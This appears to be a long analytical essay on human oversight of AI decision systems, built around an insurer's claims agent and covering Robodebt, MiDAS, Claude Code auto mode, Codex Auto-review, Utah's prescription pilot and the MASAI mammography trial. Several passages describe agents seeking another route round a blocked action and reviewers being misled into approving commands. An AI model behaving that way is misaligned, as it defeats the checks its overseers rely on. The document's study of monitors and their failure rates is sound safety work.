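Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is abstract but implies practical things an insurer would have to give its adjusters. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) supplies many of the details. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so no insurer has to follow it.

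Causal power means the adjuster can change what happens. The insurer would have to hold back the refusal until the adjuster had finished the review, provide an easy-to-use override, and state in the job description that adjusters may use it. The EDPS would also let adjusters halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. An adjuster who found "gradual leak" in six files from the same street could then stop the agent before it processed a seventh.

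Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The adjuster would need the photographs, a list of the records the agent did and did not request, and training on the agent's past mistakes. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers might form their own view before seeing the system's answer, because people who have seen an answer tend to notice the evidence that fits it. This would probably help with the kitchen claim, but the adjuster would then repeat much of the agent's work.

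Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, rotation between tasks and no other duties during oversight, but lets the employer set the maximum. Like Spain's AI supervisor, the EDPS suggests planting errors, much as airport security systems insert fake threats into X-ray images.

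Fitting intentions means the adjuster wants to prevent harm and gives proper weight to everyone's interests. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, because an adjuster whose bonus depends on low payouts has a reason to agree with a refusal. Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers may also avoid overriding a system if each override requires a report. The insurer could ask for a short reason whether the adjuster agrees with the system or not, and stop rewarding the number of files closed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work may encourage good intentions, but notes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad ones.

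The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. That could double the cost of review, and an insurer that bought an agent to save on staff would have little reason to do it voluntarily.

### Why review has failed so far

Critics object that reviewers often approve whatever the machine proposes. Defenders reply that employers have rarely given reviewers a fair chance to do anything else, and the EDPS describes several cases that support this.

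Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the Robodebt scheme, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that put quantity ahead of accuracy. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust pupils' grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

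These cases provide little evidence about whether proper review works, because none of the organisations tried it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the Polish advisers often lacked causal power, and the targets set under Robodebt discouraged fitting intentions.

Defenders of the requirement could excuse any failure by deciding afterwards that the review was not real. Expertise alone is not enough, since even experienced radiologists became less accurate in one experiment when an AI tool gave them wrong suggestions. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Some operators have caught automated errors, but the benefits of training and of showing reviewers how confident the system is have been inconsistent. To make this defense testable, defenders would have to specify in advance what caseload, evidence and authority they consider adequate, and then accept the result if reviewers still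 missed the errors.

If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, the EDPS says, the organisation should fix the problem before putting the system into use. This condition complicates the case for review, because an agent that meets it will make few mistakes, and people relax when they watch a reliable agent, as Passi and Singh noted. That weakens the argument from unusual facts most, since it depends on the reviewer noticing the rare case that the agent got wrong. The arguments for a hearing and for a limit on speed are less affected because they apply even if the adjuster almost always agrees with the agent.

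## The case for holding organisations responsible instead of reviewers

An adjuster who almost always agrees with the agent is still useful to the insurer. If the homeowner complains, the insurer can reply that a trained person looked at her claim, and if the refusal was wrong, it can blame the adjuster. Some critics think human review often protects the organisation that bought the system more than the people affected by its decisions. They would hold the organisation responsible for choosing the system and for the conditions in which people supervise it.

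### Two flaws in oversight policies

The argument was first worked out for governments. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by machine. Fourteen stress that officials must remain free to depart from the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

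Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. An organisation can get around the wording of a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and American judges have often overridden algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which put more people in jail. Under policies that require meaningful review, reviewers must understand the system and weigh all the evidence. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

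This is to be expected, since an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

The second objection is that if reviewers cannot catch the errors, requiring review makes a faulty system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges passing sentence could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew the program could be inaccurate and biased, but it relied on judges' discretion to deal with that. It upheld the sentence before it because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The court never settled whether COMPAS was good enough to trust. As Green points out, a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to trust.

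An insurer could also tell investors that its claims agent is more consistent than any adjuster, while telling the regulator that an adjuster checks every refusal.

Part of Green's case is outdated because Green assumes that algorithms apply fixed rules, whereas agents can read documents such as a plumber's report. But agents don't make reviewing easier, because they give the reviewer much more to check.

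### Proof before use

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for a high-stakes decision, rather than simply remove the reviewer and let the algorithm run alone. The agency would first have to consider whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban facial recognition by police outright, for example. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People alone would make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm was untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could assist only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

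If people were to use the algorithm in their decisions, the agency would have to test how well the two work together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before it could deploy the system. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

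Defenders of review could welcome the testing, since it would stop them from explaining away every failure afterwards. An insurer might plant twenty misread photographs among two hundred old claims, give the claims to its adjusters at their normal caseload, and count how many of the twenty they caught. If the adjusters caught only three, the insurer could not present them as a safeguard. The EU's AI Act demands much less, requiring some deployers to describe their oversight to the authorities but not to show that it works or wait for approval.

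The approval stage is harder to transfer to a private company, because nobody votes on an insurer's claims software the way a city council can vote on police cameras. An insurance regulator could approve it instead, but would have to decide whether the insurer must repeat the tests each time the agent's maker replaces the model.

### What the person is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide, partly because they disagree with each other. Their complaint is that legislators put a person into the process without saying why. They identify nine roles, which might look like this in a claims office:

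| Role | What the adjuster is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that "gradual leak" is wrong |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the agent when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give the homeowner reasons for the refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat her as a person and not as a data record |
| Accountability | Answer for the refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that the insurer has done something about AI |
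| Friction | Slow the refusals down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help her deal with the system |

The powers an adjuster needs depend on the adjuster's role. An adjuster who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who explains refusals must understand them but need not be able to reverse them, and one who is there to absorb blame needs no power at all. Unless the law names the role, nobody can tell whether the adjuster is fulfilling it. Crootof and colleagues suggest requiring a system's designers or users to declare the human reviewer's role. Those who defend their answer well would face lighter scrutiny, and those who refuse to answer could be fined.

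They also describe a case that complicates Green's argument. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. It accused people, and could start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that even bad review can spare many people a false accusation. Green could fairly answer that a system with a 93% error rate should never have been running, and that a 44% error rate with reviewers doesn't justify using it.

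Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine together, as American railway rules do. Designers of automatic train-stopping systems must allow for operators' limited memory and attention, keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, and give timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about how people will perform, so that someone can later compare them with experience. Rules this detailed are expensive, and they come from an industry where failures kill people. But a much shorter rule for claims agents, such as requiring the photograph to appear beside the note, would be cheap.

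### What it takes to oversee an agent

Passi and Singh apply similar thinking to agents in their July 2026 study for Data & Society, an American research institute. The laboratory they observed was testing how well coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, did ordinary research tasks. They conclude that oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
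- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret its steps as well as its output.
- **Control:** the user can limit its tools and data, or forbid certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the user can pause, redirect or undo its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to people who can't tell when to press it. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on intervention and sometimes control. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done.

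Auditing an agent's finished work can expose a faulty method, as it did when an agent used one fly to represent the whole group, but somebody has to reconstruct the method from long and scattered records. Asking the agent to explain itself is easier but unreliable, because its explanation may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Monitoring means following the work as it happens. In one task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the labels with a simple plot, because a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. The plot would reveal a gross error but could miss a subtle one. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

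Steering means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. The team argued about how much to put in the prompt. A short prompt left the agent to choose its own method, while a detailed one risked doing the scientific thinking for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run. An insurer could also instruct its agent to request the water company's log for every leak, but only if someone had thought of the log beforehand.

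Passi and Singh want builders to explain what each setting does, show people only what they need, and let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Before buying an agent to deploy, organisations should insist on access to logs and a right to independent assessment. They should also decide in advance what counts as an incident and who may halt the agent or withdraw its credentials, and give those people time and training.

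Defenders of review want much the same for adjusters, but they differ from Passi and Singh on who has failed when it is missing. If an insurer allows three minutes per file and the adjuster overlooks the split pipe, Passi and Singh would look first at the insurer and the agent's maker. However, the researchers they observed had designed the tasks themselves and knew what a sound method looked like. Passi and Singh also did not test whether their recommendations work.

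### The industry version

Some of the companies that sell agents now also criticise human-in-the-loop review. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares reviewers to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He says people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine has long experience in security, but he supports the analogy with no measurements of Amazon's own reviewers.

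The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end", in more detail. Whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if they don't approve each step. Each agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric", not that Eric did it. Amazon also prohibits certain destructive actions, limits each agent's privileges and adjusts its permissions to the task. Brandwine concedes that agents can get around a refusal. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result.

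This accountability is narrower than Green's, because it falls on the person who deployed the agent, not on the leaders who chose to rely on it. That person at least made a choice and may have set the permissions, unlike an adjuster who sees only a summary and clicks a button. But at an insurer, the person who deployed the agent could be a junior engineer following the head of claims' instructions. The log would show whose agent refused the homeowner's claim, but not whether the refusal was right.

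According to The Next Web, IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". Presumably, IBM means that this shifts blame from the organisation to the reviewer. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) had already described people who obscure their responsibility for a decision by inserting technology into it. An insurer could do both, by blaming the AI agent for refusing a claim and the adjuster for failing to stop it.

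Amazon has a commercial interest in this debate. It sells an AI recruiter that conducts voice interviews with no human in the loop, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, and such products are worth less if buyers must assign a person to every step. Brandwine could still be right about attention, but his examples are about scripts and databases, and Amazon's own cloud terms still require appropriate human oversight of consequential decisions about people.

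### Amazon's senior reviewers

Amazon had added human reviewers three months before that interview, after its retail site suffered several serious outages in one week of March 2026. One lasted six hours and stopped customers from checking out. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code had not caused it. An engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

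Defenders of review can reasonably point out that Amazon turned to experienced people when its own sales were at risk. Brandwine's position allows for this, since he told Lyons that human approval should be used "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". A speaker at AWS's *re:Invent 2025* conference had also recommended deliberate checkpoints for multi-agent systems. If a change that could close a shop for six hours deserves a senior reviewer, a decision to refuse someone an operation seems to deserve one too.

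The reviews also depended on having enough engineers. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a sharply critical commentary from Last Week in AWS, says that Amazon blamed its engineers instead of its AI tool after an earlier incident. It says Amazon then proposed mandatory peer review of AI-generated changes while laying off thousands of the people who would have to do it. If that account is fair, a company can talk about accountability for the whole system and still blame the employee closest to the failure.

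### Nobody to hear the case

Suppose an insurer does everything these critics ask. It tests the agent before launch, keeps good logs, and has its head of claims reread 500 refusals a month. Ten of those are wrong, which may be fewer than the adjusters used to get wrong. The insurer can account for its system to a regulator, but the homeowner's refusal was not in the sample, and nobody has answered her.

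A 2023 post on the Blog of the APA, published by the American Philosophical Association, argues that a rejected applicant cannot usefully blame a computer and may not know whom to petition. She could sue, and *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, proposes shifting liability from reviewers to people outside the loop. But few people would go to court over something as small as a kitchen floor.

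Green objects that a right to human review after a decision leaves the work of challenging it to the person it harmed. This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but it doesn't justify removing them. Crootof and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that a human presence in itself makes a decision more respectful from the weaker claim that people need a way to add context and contest the result. An officer who handled only disputes and had the authority to pay could meet that need without signing routine refusals.

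Such an officer could also help people who never complain. Once the homeowner had proved that her pipe burst, the insurer could use its logs to find and reopen every other claim in her street that the agent had marked "gradual leak".

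## The case for automated checks and for removing the reviewer where evidence allows

Supporters of automated checks would organise most oversight of agents so that software does the routine checking, while people set the limits and handle exceptions. For example, an officer who hears only disputed claims has time for each one because software has dealt with the rest. An organisation could stop reviewing a kind of work altogether once the agent had shown that it did the work well.

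Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a guide for software engineers, that agents should get more freedom only as the evidence for it builds up. Osmani would ask how quickly people will know that an agent is wrong, how cleanly they can undo its work, and what would prove it right. A programming agent can do well on these questions, since a failed test may expose a mistake within minutes and the programmer can restore the old code. The claims agent does badly, because the insurer may never discover a wrong refusal, cannot undo the weeks a customer spent without a kitchen floor, and relies for evidence on a file that the agent itself wrote.

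Supporters also argue that too many approval requests can leave people less protected. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe how frustrated users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, switch off its restrictions or write rules that let it run any command beginning with "python". An imperfect automated check may protect these users better than a strict manual one they have disabled.

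### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's Claude Code used to show a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, the automated reviewer that answers most of these prompts is a separate AI model called a classifier. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to do things like run a command or open a web page. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens to each one:

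1. Claude Code lets harmless calls through. These include reading and searching files, and also editing files inside the project, because the programmer can review and undo those edits later. Users can add narrow exceptions of their own, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script.
2. All other calls go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision.
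3. The classifier compares the call with more than twenty rules against things like mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data elsewhere. It also considers whether the user authorised the action. If a user says "cancel my job", for example, the agent may not pick the job with the most similar name and delete it.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic has tuned it to block when in doubt. If it blocks the call, it considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.
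5. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where there is no user to ask, it stops.

The classifier can never approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, and Anthropic also lets administrators block chosen actions before they reach the classifier. Those limits hold even when the classifier misjudges a request.

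Auto mode spread quickly. Anthropic introduced it in March as a research preview for one business plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In late October Anthropic extended the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Large corporate customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default.

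Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, in which the classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than the testers did. But the published results cover only Claude Code, and the October extension reaches many people who use Claude for other work. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What OpenAI and Google Cloud do

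OpenAI released a similar check, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can use, and most of its actions there need no approval. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues assign approval to a separate agent because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as one more obstacle.

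In an illustration using 10,000 actions, Codex carries out 9,280 inside the sandbox and refers 720 to the reviewer, which approves 713. Of the seven it refuses, Codex finds a safer route for four and asks the user about three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide all 720 requests.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. It typically receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and can look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can therefore check whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up, which Anthropic's classifier cannot do. However, a persuasive but wrong message from the agent might sway OpenAI's reviewer.

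Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, but the automated reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if OpenAI's or the employer's policy does not let users override that kind of refusal. In most human-in-the-loop systems, by contrast, the person makes the final decision.

Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, described a similar change in cybersecurity in April. He said the industry had moved from human-led defence, through human-in-the-loop, to "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", The Next Web reports. Agents do the routine work at machine speed, and people oversee them without approving each action. That makes sense if an attacker can steal a database before an analyst has read the first alert. A wrongly blocked connection is also usually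 easy to restore, unlike a wrongly refused operation.

### Doctors and prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can gradually take over a decision that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. When a patient runs out of refills, a chatbot made by Doctronic confirms the patient's identity, finds the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about medical history, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It then either recommends a renewal of up to 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. The system covers about 190 common drugs and cannot start patients on new ones.

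Utah's Office of AI Policy agreed to waive the usual rules for twelve months, and the pilot began in January 2026. In the first phase, a doctor reviews the renewals for 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. According to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, doctors will review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after they go to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a much lighter second phase, in which the company checks 10% of cases. The third phase uses random sampling. In August, the pilot was still in its first phase and doctors were reviewing every renewal.

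In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed those cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals accepted by at least one doctor to 97%. When the AI instead referred a patient to a doctor, the doctor considered this too cautious 31% of the time.

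Doctors also disagree with one another, so 100% agreement with the AI would be an unfair standard. Utah's AI office reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor might notice that a laboratory result was missing, but could easily overlook a dizzy spell that the chatbot never asked about. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

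Utah has set more exact standards in its pilot with another company, Legion. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short, though the two pilots may count agreement differently.

It also matters that Doctronic's own doctors produced the ratings, and that the five AI specialists who oversee the programme include no doctors. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked the state to suspend it. The state kept it running, saying that doctors were still reviewing every refill. It has since set up a working group with the board and begun an independent evaluation.

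Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, a pharmacist can still refer any renewal to a doctor. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state can also require changes if it sees a risk. Changes to the software are harder to deal with. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious cases. That might help patients, but the tuned system would not be quite the same as the one the doctors had tested. Michelle Mello of Stanford worries about such "scope creep", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Once people have accepted a tool, its maker may be able to alter it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

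Renewing a prescription gives the patient what he asked for but can harm him if his condition has changed. Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, would therefore be a poor model for prescriptions.

### From checking every document to sampling

In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) relied more on naming who was responsible than on measured agreement. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield AI, a law firm whose software helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. A business can upload an unpaid invoice and pay £2 for a polite reminder or £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action. The software can then prepare a court claim and trial documents.

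Approval took eight months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. The regulator wanted to know how the firm would check quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also made sure the software could not propose case law, which language models sometimes invent. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* adds that the client must approve each step and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces.

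The client's approval is a useful check on the facts, because the plumber knows whether he did the work and whether the customer paid. He is a poorer judge of the law. The customer has no say in the letter but can dispute the debt in court.

At the launch, co-founder Philip Young was checking every document himself and planned to move to "a risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results. The Law Gazette pointed out that he could not keep checking every document if the business grew quickly. In April 2026 a lawyer was still checking documents written with a language model before they went out, according to Young in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026). He said that lawyers rarely had to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". The few corrections could mean that he is right, or that the lawyers had stopped reading closely.

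In May 2026, a freelancer who had paid Garfield about £400 won £7,000 in unpaid fees after a three-hour trial in which a human barrister represented her. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports that the AI did all the legal work before the trial. This seems to conflict with Young's account, unless the article does not count a lawyer's check as legal work. One win is also little evidence of how often the documents contain mistakes.

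Young's firm largely decides for itself when to check less. The SRA monitors the firm, but its announcement gives no error rate at which the firm could move to sampling or would have to return to full checks. The named solicitors would have a strong reason to bring back full checks after a serious mistake, since they would be accountable for it.

In February 2026 the SRA also authorised LawFairy, which applies encoded immigration rules and flags cases that need human judgment, for example on whether an applicant is believable. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, told Thomas that such a system might not detect when a case falls under an exception outside its rules. This is a problem for any plan that leaves exceptions to people, because the software has to detect the exceptions first.

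### One radiologist instead of two

The best evidence for removing a reviewer comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening with AI, in which software scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

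According to The ASCO Post, interim results showed that this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and a further analysis found that it detected 29% more cancers without more false alarms. Those results did not settle whether the single reader was missing dangerous cancers, so Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

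The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 11 fewer cancers among 53,000 women (HealthDay, 2026). The trial was designed to show that the new method was no worse, and it did. It is weaker evidence that the method prevents interval cancers.

The researchers compared two complete ways of working and used cancers that appeared later to see what each had missed, which is a much tougher test than asking whether doctors agree with a machine. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded the work. Gommers and colleagues concluded that health services could consider using the method.

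In the trial, a radiologist still read every woman's images, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10. A screening service that adopted the method could keep counting interval cancers and restore the second reader for everyone if the number rose, but a rise might take two years to detect.

### Checking commands and judging people

None of these cases shows that an automated check could replace the adjuster who reviews the homeowner's refusal. If the insurer ran its claims agent under something like auto mode, an automated check on actions would miss the wrong note and the record the agent never requested, as it would in the sickness benefit claim. The classifier might check the refusal letter, but only for whether sending it would destroy something, leak data or go beyond what the insurer, as the user, had authorised by telling the agent to settle claims.

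Auto mode protects users from their own agents, so it would do little to protect the homeowner from the insurer. It is also not fully reliable at identifying what the user wants. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Its approval also would not count as human review under OpenAI's or Anthropic's usage policy.

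An insurer could build a different automated reviewer for claims, a second model that opens the photographs, compares them with the note and looks for missing records before each refusal. It could do this for all three hundred files an adjuster has to clear by five o'clock. This is probably the most promising form of the idea, but the second model might make the same mistakes as the first. If one model takes a burst pipe for a slow leak, another from the same family could easily do so too.

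Vaughan (2026) raises this concern about Codex, whose reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent it checks. Vaughan cites data showing that AI code reviewers tended to leave fewer comments on code written by the same product than on code written by another. This evidence is only indirect, because a reviewer that leaves fewer comments may be raising fewer false alarms, and reviewing code differs from approving a command. An insurer could reduce the risk by buying its reviewer from another company, though both models might still misread a blurred photograph.

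Anthropic and OpenAI also produced much of the evidence for their own products. Anthropic commissioned some outside tests, while OpenAI relied mainly on its employees' use of Codex and on artificial test cases. OpenAI's testing found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

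An independent test for insurance claims could be modeled on the Swedish trial. An insurer would randomly assign proposed refusals to either an adjuster or an automated reviewer, and outside surveyors would inspect a sample of the damaged homes in both groups. A regulator could decide in advance what error rate would bring the adjusters back. The inspections would be expensive but hard to avoid, because wrongful refusals often go undetected, unlike missed cancers, which usually become apparent in time. When a homeowner pays to repair the floor herself, the insurer's records still list the cause as a gradual leak.

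## Do people supervising agents catch dangerous actions?

Most of the evidence on how well people supervise agents comes from programming, not insurance. Programmers answer permission prompts all day, companies record their answers, and it is usually clear whether a command was dangerous.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for the experiment it published in August 2026. The testers thought they were in a coding study, and they answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run in either case.

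The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer had allowed, so adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The difference is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

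The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs. Some may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment could not hurt anyone. A programmer would probably look harder at a command that could erase their own laptop. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often programmers catch dangerous actions at work. Still, they would have to catch them more than six times as often to match the automated reviewer.

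Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it announced in the same post as its decision to make auto mode the default. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which reduces this concern. However, the comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also count the harmless commands that each side blocked.

### How programmers answer prompts at work

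In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people approve out of habit, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a programmer who caught every dangerous one would still approve 99.9% of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people catch dangerous commands.

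Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a more revealing figure, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and users can compare it with what they wanted, while a permission prompt often interrupts them with a line of code. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so we can't tell from this figure whether they would spot a harmful step.

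Many prompts also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains, which even a programmer can't tell from the prompt.

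Users often see no permission prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, felt that following an agent too closely turned its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged every session for review, and the accounts had all agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 on the ten-point harm scale. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions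 and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

These sessions are more realistic than the experiment, but users chose between manual approval and auto mode instead of being assigned at random, and their choice may well depend on how dangerous the work is. If they follow Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes changes by hand, manual sessions will include more of the work in which serious harm is possible. Someone trying auto mode on a hobby project, for example, has no live database to damage. The bias could also run the other way if cautious people prefer manual approval and make fewer risky requests.

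Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for trivial matters, the share with serious harm will fall even if the agent does just as much damage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in each group either. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer, though it is better evidence that serious harm can happen even when a person is approving actions.

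### Four hundred code reviewers

A permission prompt takes seconds to answer. Code review is slower and somewhat closer to what an adjuster does with a finished file. A programmer examines the agent's completed change to a program before it becomes part of the project.

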